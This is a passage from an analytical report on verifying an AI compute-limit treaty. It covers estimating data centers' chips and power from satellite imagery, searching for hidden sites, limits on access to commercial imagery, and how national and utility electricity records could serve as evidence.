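The last step turns power into computing. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it looks at its own estimates of what the owner had bought about three months before the building opened. For a Microsoft site that was running by the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes Nvidia's B200. The number of chips follows from the power that each one needs:

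*number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead)*

The overhead covers the rest of the server and the other computing equipment, and is 1.74 for most chips not made by Nvidia. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100's gives the site's total in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses speed in 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. The result therefore matches the draft treaty's definition for any chip that is also twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

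The methodology attaches no general error figure to the choice of chip. That choice can matter more than any mistake in counting fans.

### Checking announcements at Ajman and Colossus

Satellite images can give more reliable estimates of dates than of computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested this on a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the builder Khazna had announced a 100 MW data center with 20 halls. It compared Khazna's statements with Sentinel-2 images and sharper Google Earth images, all taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

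Satellite images support Khazna's first statement, made on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line across it, which a sharper image a month later showed to be the beginning of a road. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

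Khazna claimed more progress than it had made. A party to a compute limit would instead have a motive to understate its progress, and might describe a working data center as unfinished. A dated series of images would be evidence against that claim too.

The second site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, was already running about 200,000 chips. The Federation of American Scientists used an Airbus image from October 2025 to identify the main hall, three substations, gas turbines, backup generators, chillers and cooling towers. The northwestern substation was rated at 150 MW and the southeastern one was about as large, so the Federation inferred that its capacity was similar. The local utility's announcements broadly confirmed this. Epoch AI's estimates based on the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

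Counting the turbines worked better. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 photographs from a chartered plane showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra ones, and the October satellite image shows 12. A satellite could also have revealed the excess, according to the study. A treaty verifier would make a similar comparison between permitted and observed numbers, but this one was possible because turbines stand outdoors.

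Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because analysts can hardly determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from them. The Federation of American Scientists defends the images as a way to check on construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Both accept that the images don't show the chips themselves. At best, an image taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned.

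### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a harder test because its chips and nearly all the records about it are Chinese. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined it for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They consider it one of the largest AI data centers in China. In a broad search of the country's main hubs, they found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

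The campus's western, southern and northern zones have nearly identical three-story buildings, but their cooling differs. In August 2026, one building in the northern zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor had no visible cooling. Roofs in the southern zone were crowded with cooling towers and chillers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space, and so need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the northern buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips and left them out.

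That left four buildings, with cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI checked this figure against the substation, at 304 MW, and the backup generators, at 230 MW. The three numbers are reassuringly close, though they may not measure the same thing. If the substation's 304 MW has to supply the whole facility, the computers would get about 234 MW, using the ratio of 1.3 between facility and IT power that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives as typical.

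Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centers, nevertheless puts the current IT power at only 170 MW, for two reasons. Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks are in use, which reduces 286 MW to about 217 MW. It also excludes a finished building that would add about 46 MW but showed no sign of operation, and which it expects to start operating in December 2026.

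To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed four months pass between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have taken about 11 percent of all 910Cs sold by March 2026, which they find plausible.

The 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which spans a factor of almost four. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would span only a factor of two. The two figures use different confidence levels, but the comparison suggests that much of the uncertainty comes from something other than the cooling.

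Some of the evidence also came from China. The occupancy rate is a published figure for the surrounding development zone. A local government notice about completed paperwork helped Epoch AI date the fourth building, and Epoch AI's estimate for the next building starts from a report that it can support 100,000 AI chips. Under a compute limit, a government with something to hide could stop publishing such details, leaving analysts with the cooling estimate but not the information used to correct it.

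### Whether a finished building is in use

At Horinger, analysts found signs of activity in ordinary daylight images. One showed what looked like condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had colored "ghosts". A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so fan blades leave these colored traces only when they are moving.

Repeated images then narrow down when a building began operating. On March 5, 2026, one southern building had its cooling towers, but there was no vapor and a crane still stood over the building. By May 12 its fans were turning and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI counted it as operational. Turning fans show that some cooling is running, but not whether the hall behind them is full.

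Thermal images would give more direct evidence because they record heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones to work out when a data center has started operating and what kinds of cooling and power equipment it has. Flying drones is practical in Tennessee or Texas, but a foreign government could not fly one over Inner Mongolia without China's consent.

The best prospect named so far for thermal imaging from orbit is HotSat-2, which SatVu launched on March 30, 2026. Its images have a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists expects warm roofs and walls, waste heat from chillers and heat from substations to be visible at that scale, but it did not test this and leaves it to future research. A cooling-tower fan five meters wide would cover only one or two pixels. Analysts could probably use such images to tell a working building from an idle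 one, and a series of images might show that half the cooling units on a roof are always cold. This would be useful at a site such as Z.ai's 1-gigawatt data center, which had only partly started up when its completion became public.

Estimating a data center's power use in megawatts from its heat would be harder. A roof's temperature also depends on the sun and wind, and an evaporative cooling tower releases much of its heat as water vapor. Thermal images also could not show which chips produced the heat or what they were computing.

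### The same cooling, very different computing

Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents at 170 MW work out to about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the directory entry for a site in Nebraska, gives 199,000 at 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. These averages hide large differences between buildings. The table gives the increase that Epoch AI records as each building starts operating:

| Building | Start of operation | IT power added (MW) | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
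|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| Omaha 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 | 610 |
| Omaha 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| Omaha 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| Omaha 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 | 401,000 | 5,100 |
| Horinger 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 | 450 |
| Horinger 4 | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 | 490 |
| Horinger 5 | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 | 480 |
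| Horinger 6 | February 2028 (projection) | 135 | 37,000 | 270 |

Google's first building in Omaha provides only slightly more computing per megawatt than Huawei's buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the third building has almost three times the computing of the first with the same IT power, because it assumes that Google filled the third with newer chips. The last two buildings would bring the difference in computing per megawatt to a factor of ten, but their figures are forecasts, and Google had not begun either building by May 2026.

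Newer chips do not always provide more compute per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Huawei's next building to hold 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips, each equivalent to about half an H100, and its compute per megawatt would be the lowest in the table. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic performance, so they don't reflect faster memory.

A verifier in China would worry that a hall contains better chips than anyone assumed. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. If Horinger used its 170 MW to run those Nvidia chips instead of Ascends, it would provide about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and the roofs could look much the same. Smugglers have brought enough Nvidia chips into China to make this substitution possible at a few large sites.

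The estimate for Horinger also cannot serve as an independent check on Huawei's production, because it takes the type of chip from estimates of Huawei's sales. If Huawei secretly made a better chip and installed it at Horinger, the published figure would stay the same. Some of Epoch AI's figures for chips owned by xAI and Amazon raise a similar problem because they come from its own analysis of those companies' data centers, so it tries to use only the independent parts.

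The images provide independent evidence of a site's power, which limits how much computing it could run. But a cautious upper limit is very high. If every rack were full and all four of Horinger's densely cooled buildings held Nvidia's newest chips, the 286 MW of cooling would support about 340,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times Epoch AI's central estimate.

### Spare cooling, empty racks and other work

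Cooling equipment shows what a building could support, and owners often install more than they need. Electronics Cooling lists redundancy as one advantage of having many fans, because the array keeps working when some fail.

Even an accurate measurement of cooling capacity might greatly overstate IT power, as one of Google's buildings in Omaha shows. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers there, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity, making this one of the model's best results. Even with the full overhead of 1.2 that Epoch AI uses for Google, the cooling formula would have given at least 175 MW of IT power, more than twice the 79 MW that the directory lists for each building at the site. Spare towers may account for much of the difference,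 and Epoch AI may also have relied on other evidence for its lower figure.

Empty racks have a similar effect. The 76 percent occupancy at Horinger is an average for the whole development zone, and Huawei's own halls may differ. The three working buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents if full and about 53,000 if half empty.

Some of the equipment may also not be used for AI. Cottier and Bye think the Horinger campus probably serves many kinds of customers, and even a building designed for AI can hold ordinary cloud servers. The AI computing at a site may not all go to one model either. Epoch AI points out that a data center can run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several users. The 81,000 H100-equivalents are therefore an upper limit on the largest training run at Horinger, with no indication that one is taking place.

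All three errors make an estimate too high, which could lead to a false accusation but would not help a violator. Hidden cooling would help a violator because it makes an estimate too low. Horinger's northern zone was excluded on the reasoning that few visible cooling units mean few AI chips, and the same reasoning would exclude a standard Amazon building full of Trainium chips. Epoch AI considers such designs rare among modern AI data centers, but a government that knew how analysts make their estimates would have a reason to copy them.

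How much the errors matter depends on the limit. At the training speed assumed in the draft treaty's commentary, 81,000 H100-equivalents would take about 150 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. It would take 85 days at the high end of Epoch AI's range and 330 days at the low end. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the uncertainty hardly matters, because even at the low end Horinger would exceed the limit in less than four days, so inspectors would need to monitor it whatever its exact size.

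Chip accounting needs more precision than satellite images alone provide. If China declared 36,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, the bottom of the range, images alone could not prove the declaration false. The central estimate is 45,000 higher, but that difference might reflect empty racks and spare cooling rather than undeclared chips.

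## Searching for unknown data centers from above

Analysts could measure the cooling at Horinger because they already knew where the campus was. To find an undeclared site, they would have to pick it out from all the other buildings in a country. Mistakes are also harder to notice than at a known site, because analysts who overlook a data center have no estimate to check and correct later.

Satellite images detailed enough for measurement are poorly suited to searching a whole country. A 10 MW data center, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, fits in roughly 2,000 square meters, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That building would cover about 20 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image and about 22,000 in a commercial image with 30-centimeter pixels, but analysts have to buy commercial images one place at a time. They can therefore scan a country for new roofs using free images, but they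 need some reason to look closely at a particular roof.

### A test of automatic detection

The main public evidence on how small a data center satellites can find comes from *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that sorts images by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed four smaller ones. Those four, with capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

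Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites the sample contained, where the images came from or how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data center. The sample size matters because a perfect score rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only miss rates above roughly three divided by the number of sites tested. If Clymer tested 30 large sites, the program might still miss one in ten, compared with one in a hundred if he tested 300.

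The result for small sites is even weaker. A program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss all four about one time in sixteen, so the four misses don't prove that small sites can't be found. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be 4 MW or 9 MW. The 10 MW figure is a round number above that gap.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis. They argue that it is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but that it doesn't establish the smallest size that can be detected, because a more determined search might find smaller sites and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public ones. However, the program may do worse in practice, because Clymer could only test it on known data centers, which may be easier to recognize than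 unknown ones.

The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, verifiers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as highly uncertain.

Analysts look for cooling equipment, so the detection limit depends on how much heat a site produces, and the amount of computing behind that heat depends on the chips. A 10 MW site would hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents at the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's chips at Horinger, and about 14,000 at the efficiency of Google's third building in Omaha.

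### Why small sites look ordinary

Koopmanschap and Barten explain the drop in detection by comparing the cooling of three sizes of data center with the equipment on American commercial buildings:

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | How common the equipment is in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | cooling towers: 43 percent of buildings above 18,500 square meters, 3 percent of the rest |
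| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | central chillers: 3 percent of buildings, 19 percent of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a few small cooling units with outdoor condensers | packaged air conditioners: 43 percent of buildings, 58 percent of floor space |

The largest type of cooling equipment makes economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. Cooling towers are far more common on very large buildings than on smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building looks out of place. At 1 MW, manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes also found on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices. At 0.1 MW, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its condensers look like those of a shop or small office.

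The percentages support this argument less than they seem to. Cooling towers appear on 3 percent of the smaller buildings, and central chillers on 3 percent of all buildings, so the equipment is about equally rare in the first two cases. Three percent of a million buildings is still 30,000. A 10 MW site stands out because its cooling plant is large compared with the building, and the statistics don't measure that. They also include small rooftop towers and buildings up to nine times as large as the data center in the example. A verifier searching China would need similar figures for Chinese buildings, which may have a different mix of equipment.

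Drones and crewed aircraft can photograph a building from the side and capture details a few centimeters across. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such images to resolve some of the doubtful cases. But aircraft can also photograph only the outside, and they need permission to enter the country's airspace.

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because the chips give off so much heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, since the chips and their cooling run constantly. SatVu, the company behind HotSat-2, published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, but this target was much larger than the data centers that daylight images might miss. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the town's best-known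 mine uses 700 MW, which is 70 times the size at which Clymer's test suggests daylight images begin to fail. Thermal searches could also mistake bitcoin mines for AI data centers, since both run around the clock and give off heat.

Scher and Thiergart note that agencies already have ways to detect underground construction. But the seismic and acoustic sensors that could detect a working facility have to be near it, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion about a known site.

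### A thousand wrong leads

A search also incorrectly flags some ordinary buildings as data centers. Because undeclared sites are rare, even an accurate method can produce far more of these false alarms than correct detections.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a country has a million commercial and industrial buildings, and ten of them are undeclared data centers. A program examines images of them all, finds all ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It returns about 1,010 leads, of which only one in a hundred is real. The general rule is:

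*share of leads that are real = real sites found ÷ (real sites found + other buildings × false-alarm rate)*

With the same ten sites and a million buildings, the result changes with the false-alarm rate as follows:

| Buildings wrongly flagged | Wrong leads | Share of leads that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9 percent |
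| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50 percent |

A program's false-alarm rate is therefore as important as the share of real sites it finds, and measuring it takes a large test. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would have to run the program on about 3,000 ordinary buildings without a false alarm. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 buildings.

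Smaller data centers are harder to identify because more buildings resemble them. A program adjusted to catch 1 MW sites will flag more hospitals and hotels. If the verifier makes the program stricter to exclude those buildings, it will miss more data centers.

Some leads will be data centers that break no rule. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, so even a perfect data center classifier would also return sites that host websites, bank records and video. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range has only 70 percent confidence. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Companies have built many more data centers since then.

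The verifier could immediately cross declared AI sites off the list, but ordinary data centers would stay on it unless the agreement required parties to declare those too. Requiring them to declare large ordinary data centers would be a fairly easy way to shorten the search.

### From an image to a suspicion

A list of 1,010 leads is still useful because it narrows a million buildings to a number that people can examine. Sharp images cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each, so buying one of every lead would cost between about a hundred thousand and several million dollars, which a government could easily afford. Suppose, again with invented figures, that analysts used those images to dismiss 95 percent of the wrong leads but also mistakenly dismissed one of the ten real sites. They would be left with 59 leads, nine of them real.

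Each further check removes wrong leads but may also remove some real sites. The most useful checks use a different kind of evidence, since a second look at the same roof is likely to repeat the first mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend satellites as a first filter for sites of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, followed by other evidence such as electricity use. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect images to work best together with inspections of suspect sites. They also propose using the records of companies that supply data centers, because a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. For example, a delivery of large chillers to an address with no declared data center would be a reason to buy a satellite image of that address.

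Nuclear verification already combines satellite images with inspections. Wasil and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency routinely uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan its inspections. The images help the agency decide where to send inspectors, who then find out what is in the building.

Public researchers also tend to start with other sources before turning to images. Epoch AI learns of most data centers from company announcements, news, social media and other databases. When it knows only the county or city, it searches images of that area by eye. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts looked for freshly cleared land, found buildings of the right shape and matched them to a known Amazon data center in Indiana. If the images don't settle the location, permits and other documents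 often give the address.

Images sometimes reveal a site nobody was looking for. While Epoch AI was studying a Meta data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, it noticed others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But it was looking in a place where companies were known to build data centers, and it could compare the buildings with earlier examples. We can't infer from these finds how well the same analysts would do searching a whole country without a tip.

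### How complete the public searches are

Koopmanschap and Barten calculated that the sites in Epoch AI's database held 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. By November 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 45 percent of a larger total. Epoch AI deliberately selects large sites, mostly ones that began operating in 2024 or later, so neither figure measures how many data centers a search can find. The database lists 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. They average about 157 MW each, nearly 16 times the size at which detection becomes doubtful, and range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW.

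Epoch AI expects some data centers to be too obscure to appear in any source, and it warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI is searching more satellite images to find data centers it has missed.

The coverage figure also depends on chip accounting, because Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the computing it has located by an estimate of all the AI computing that companies have sold. Even with sales records, the figure is rough, as the wide range around the 45 percent shows. If a country makes its own chips and outsiders don't know how many, they can't tell what share of its computing they have found. If they located 900,000 H100-equivalents, for example, they couldn't tell from the images whether the country held one million or two million in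 total.

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) contains the largest published list of Chinese AI data centers. The intelligence company Strider compiled it by searching Chinese-language text sources for facilities described as "intelligence computing centers" or supercomputing centers. The list includes only sites that a Chinese organization owned and had publicly announced before March 2025. Of the 207 sites, 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. Two of the 207 are in Indonesia and the Philippines.

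An analyst at a Chinese government-affiliated institute counted more than 250 data centers that were finished or under construction by mid-2024. Strider's list is shorter, even though it extends to a later date and includes projects that are only planned. The two counts may use different definitions, so the gap doesn't show that Strider missed 43 sites. If both lists were public, researchers could compare them name by name. A large overlap would suggest that each is nearly complete, although both could still be missing the same unannounced sites.

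Strider and SCSP found published computing capacities for 94 of the operating centers, which add up to about 350 billion billion operations per second. If the figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, the average is about 3,800 H100-equivalents, and a site of that size would need about 8 MW at Horinger's efficiency. This average could be too low, because the sources often don't state the type of arithmetic, and figures for 32-bit arithmetic would roughly double it. It could also overstate the size of a typical center, because Strider counted the full planned capacity of projects built in stages and a few very large centers probably pull the average up. Many of China's openly announced AI data centers may therefore be about as small as the sites that Clymer's program missed, or fall in the size range that he didn't test.

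Chinese policy gives searchers some idea of where to begin. Under the "East Data, West Compute" program, the government has named regional hubs for data centers and wants the largest data centers in western regions with plenty of clean energy, such as Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. According to Strider and SCSP, a 2023 policy document called for the hubs to receive 60 percent of new computing capacity. Cottier and Bye searched these hubs for sites comparable to Horinger. A thorough search of the hubs would cover far fewer buildings than a search of the whole country, and so produce fewer false alarms. But even if builders followed the policy exactly, 40 percent of new capacity would be elsewhere, and Strider found AI data centers in every region except Tibet.

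### Who owns the satellites

The United States and China can each watch the other without buying images from anyone. China had more than 640 remote-sensing satellites in orbit by early 2026, second only to the United States, and launched more than 120 of them in 2025, according to *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran’s war effort*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. The total includes both radar and camera satellites. The largest Chinese constellation, Jilin-1, has over 100 satellites, and its operator plans to be able to photograph any place on Earth every ten minutes. The sharpest Chinese commercial images match those of the American company Vantor.

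Chinese companies also use AI to label objects in satellite images. MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, published labeled images of American aircraft and missile-defense batteries across the Middle East, though the article notes that some of the labels are questionable. Mike Dahm, a former American naval intelligence officer, says that one sharp image can show what is at a site, and cheaper, blurrier images are then enough to follow changes. A verifier could monitor confirmed data centers with the cheaper images and save the sharp ones for new leads.

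Other governments, researchers and journalists mostly depend on the images companies are willing to sell, and in 2026 that supply proved unreliable. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February, Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, delayed its new images of the Gulf region by four days and then by two weeks. Vantor limited who could order or buy images of parts of the Middle East. Both companies said at the time that no government had ordered the restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

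In early April the US government asked all providers of satellite images to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely, according to an email from Planet to its customers described in Dawn's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. Planet agreed and applied the restriction to images taken since March 9. It would release pictures only case by case, mainly for urgent needs. Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026) adds that US law allows the government to restrict such companies for national security or foreign policy reasons.

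Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with the use of space, believes this was the first restriction to cover such a large region. In *'It probably will start a precedent'*, she warns that it could lead to more. The restriction also affected places that had nothing to do with the fighting. It covered the Gulf states, and therefore Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the Federation of American Scientists had followed the construction of Khazna's data center. Anyone continuing that study with Planet's images would have had to request an exception.

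Planet had restored its images of the region by July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Trump administration was again pressing companies in the autumn to withhold sharp images of conflict zones. By the end of November, companies were doing so at Washington's request, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that American officials and members of Congress feared Iran was using the images to target US military sites.

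Images from Chinese companies are only a partial substitute. Some Western researchers told The Economist that these companies ignore their requests, and others hesitate to pay firms that may have ties to China's armed forces. Dahm is fairly confident that the companies do nothing the Communist Party opposes, according to Hindustan Times. An independent group checking data centers in China would be unwise to depend on these companies.

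An agreement between the United States and China could protect the two governments' satellites. Wasil and colleagues suggest commitments like those in START, the American-Soviet nuclear arms treaty, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of observation. Such a promise would not oblige either government to let companies sell images to anyone else. If an international body or outside researchers were to check both sides, the agreement would also have to guarantee them images, including in wartime.

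## Electricity use and grid connections as evidence

A search from above produces a list of suspicious buildings. Evidence about electricity could help shorten the list, because every large data center needs a large power supply. Outsiders could learn about that supply from three sources. Governments publish national and regional electricity statistics, but choose what to include. Utilities record how much each customer uses, but a foreign verifier would normally need the host country's consent to see those records. Power lines, substations and generators usually stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them without anyone's permission.

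Wasil and colleagues mention espionage and devices that measure grid activity as two ways to get grid data without consent. There is no public information on how much of China's utility records foreign intelligence agencies can see. Official Chinese releases give national and sector totals, record-high loads, and growth at the main data-center hubs, but not individual customers' use. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. But state-owned companies run China's grid, so the records would come from the state under suspicion.

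### One site against the national total

Suppose China hid 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site. The computing equipment would need about 100 MW. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite a test in which an H100 server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, although the manufacturer rated it at 10.2. Such a server normally holds eight chips, so each accounted for about one kilowatt. Cooling and losses could bring the whole site to 150 MW. In a year it would use:

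*150 MW × 8,760 hours = 1.3 million MWh, or 1.3 terawatt-hours (TWh)*

Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (2026) projects that Chinese data centers will use 289 TWh in 2030, or 2.3 percent of the country's demand. Total demand would then be about 12,600 TWh, and the hidden site would use 0.01 percent of it.

The answer is almost the same with today's figures. China used 10,400 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Investor.bg's *Китай е консумирал два пъти повече електроенергия от САЩ през 2025 г*, which cites Chinese state television. An energy official expects consumption to grow by about 600 TWh a year until 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026). Chu (2026), in *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity*, reports a record peak load of 1,551 gigawatts (GW)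 for July 2026.

| Comparison | Size | Hidden site's share |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption in 2025 | 10,400 TWh | 0.013 percent |
| Projected consumption in 2030 | 12,600 TWh | 0.010 percent |
| Expected growth in one year | 600 TWh | 0.2 percent |
| Peak load in July 2026 | 1,551 GW | 0.010 percent |

The peak load had risen by 33 GW in four days, 220 times the hidden site's demand. If the site used Huawei's chips at the efficiency estimated for Horinger, it would need almost twice as much electricity, but that would still be about 0.02 percent of the total. National totals would not reveal such a site in a smaller country either. According to Epoch AI (2025), 30 GW is 2.5 percent of China's average load and 90 percent of Britain's, so a 150 MW site would use less than half a percent of Britain's average load.

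Statistics on data centers alone are narrower, but outsiders don't know exactly what they cover. China's National Energy Administration put the consumption of the country's computing centers at 170 TWh in 2025, according to Global Times' *China has 42 intelligent computing clusters with 10,000-card scale*. Rystad Energy's share of 1.2 percent for the same year implies about 125 TWh. The difference of about 45 TWh would supply 34 sites like the hidden one. Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026) gives another official figure of 49.4 TWh for "internet data services" in the first half of 2026, up 44 percent from a year earlier. Doubled to approximate a full year, that is still well below the 170 TWh for 2025, so the category probably leaves out many data centers.

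Forecasts differ even more. The Hong Kong newspaper am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告* reports that the National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 TWh in 2030, or 6 percent of national consumption. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) cites an industry projection of 774 TWh. Both figures are more than two and a half times Rystad Energy's 289 TWh. A verifier therefore couldn't spot hidden sites by looking for consumption above the forecast.

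Regional electricity figures would help only a little. According to am730, electricity use by computing in the Inner Mongolia hub grew by an average of 66.5 percent a year over three years. Rystad Energy says companies have secured projects totaling about 10 GW in Ulanqab, a city in the hub. An extra 150 MW would be 1.5 percent of that, and an ordinary construction delay could cause a larger difference.

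Power figures are also a poor guide to how many chips a country has in total. Rystad Energy expects China to have 40 GW of data-center capacity by the end of 2026, 39 percent of it for AI and other high-performance computing. At Horinger's efficiency, and after allowing for cooling, that share could power nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, about three times as many as ChinaTalk estimates are in China. Much of the capacity may be idle or run other work. By Rystad Energy's figures, Chinese data centers drew an average of about 14 GW in 2025, less than half of the 32 GW installed by the end of the year.

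### What a utility could see

A site too small to notice in national electricity totals would still be one of the largest customers on its local grid. The hidden site would draw 150 MW, about half the capacity of a substation the size of the one at Horinger. The utility would know the site's address, connection size and hourly load.

Verifiers would look for a high load that barely varies between day and night. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, so hour by hour it looks like a large, steady industrial load. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, follows their daily and weekly habits. One way to measure steadiness is the load factor:

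*load factor = average load ÷ peak load*

A site that always draws between 9 and 10 MW has a load factor above 90 percent. An office complex that draws 10 MW for ten hours and 3 MW for the other fourteen has a load factor of 59 percent.

Many electricity customers besides data centers have steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW. The mines average 75 MW, and the largest reach 500 MW. Aluminum smelters, chip fabs, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses also run around the clock. At 1 MW, supermarkets, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges have steady loads too. At 0.1 MW, the United States alone has millions of comparable commercial customers.

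Ordinary data centers produce the same pattern, and there are more of them than when Pilz and Heim made their worldwide estimate in 2023. By the end of 2025, China had 42 computing clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to an official count reported by am730. If the chips were Ascend 910Cs, each cluster would need at least 15 MW. China's data centers have a total capacity of 32 GW, enough for 3,200 sites of 10 MW, so the number of ordinary data centers above 10 MW could be many times 42.

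Utility records would therefore be most useful alongside images. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a building can look ordinary from above and still draw an unusual amount of power, or look unusual and draw an ordinary amount. In the hypothetical search of a million buildings, analysts using images found ten real sites and 1,000 false positives. If only one in a hundred of the false positives also had a large, steady load, checking electricity records would leave ten false positives without losing a real site. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers would pass both tests.

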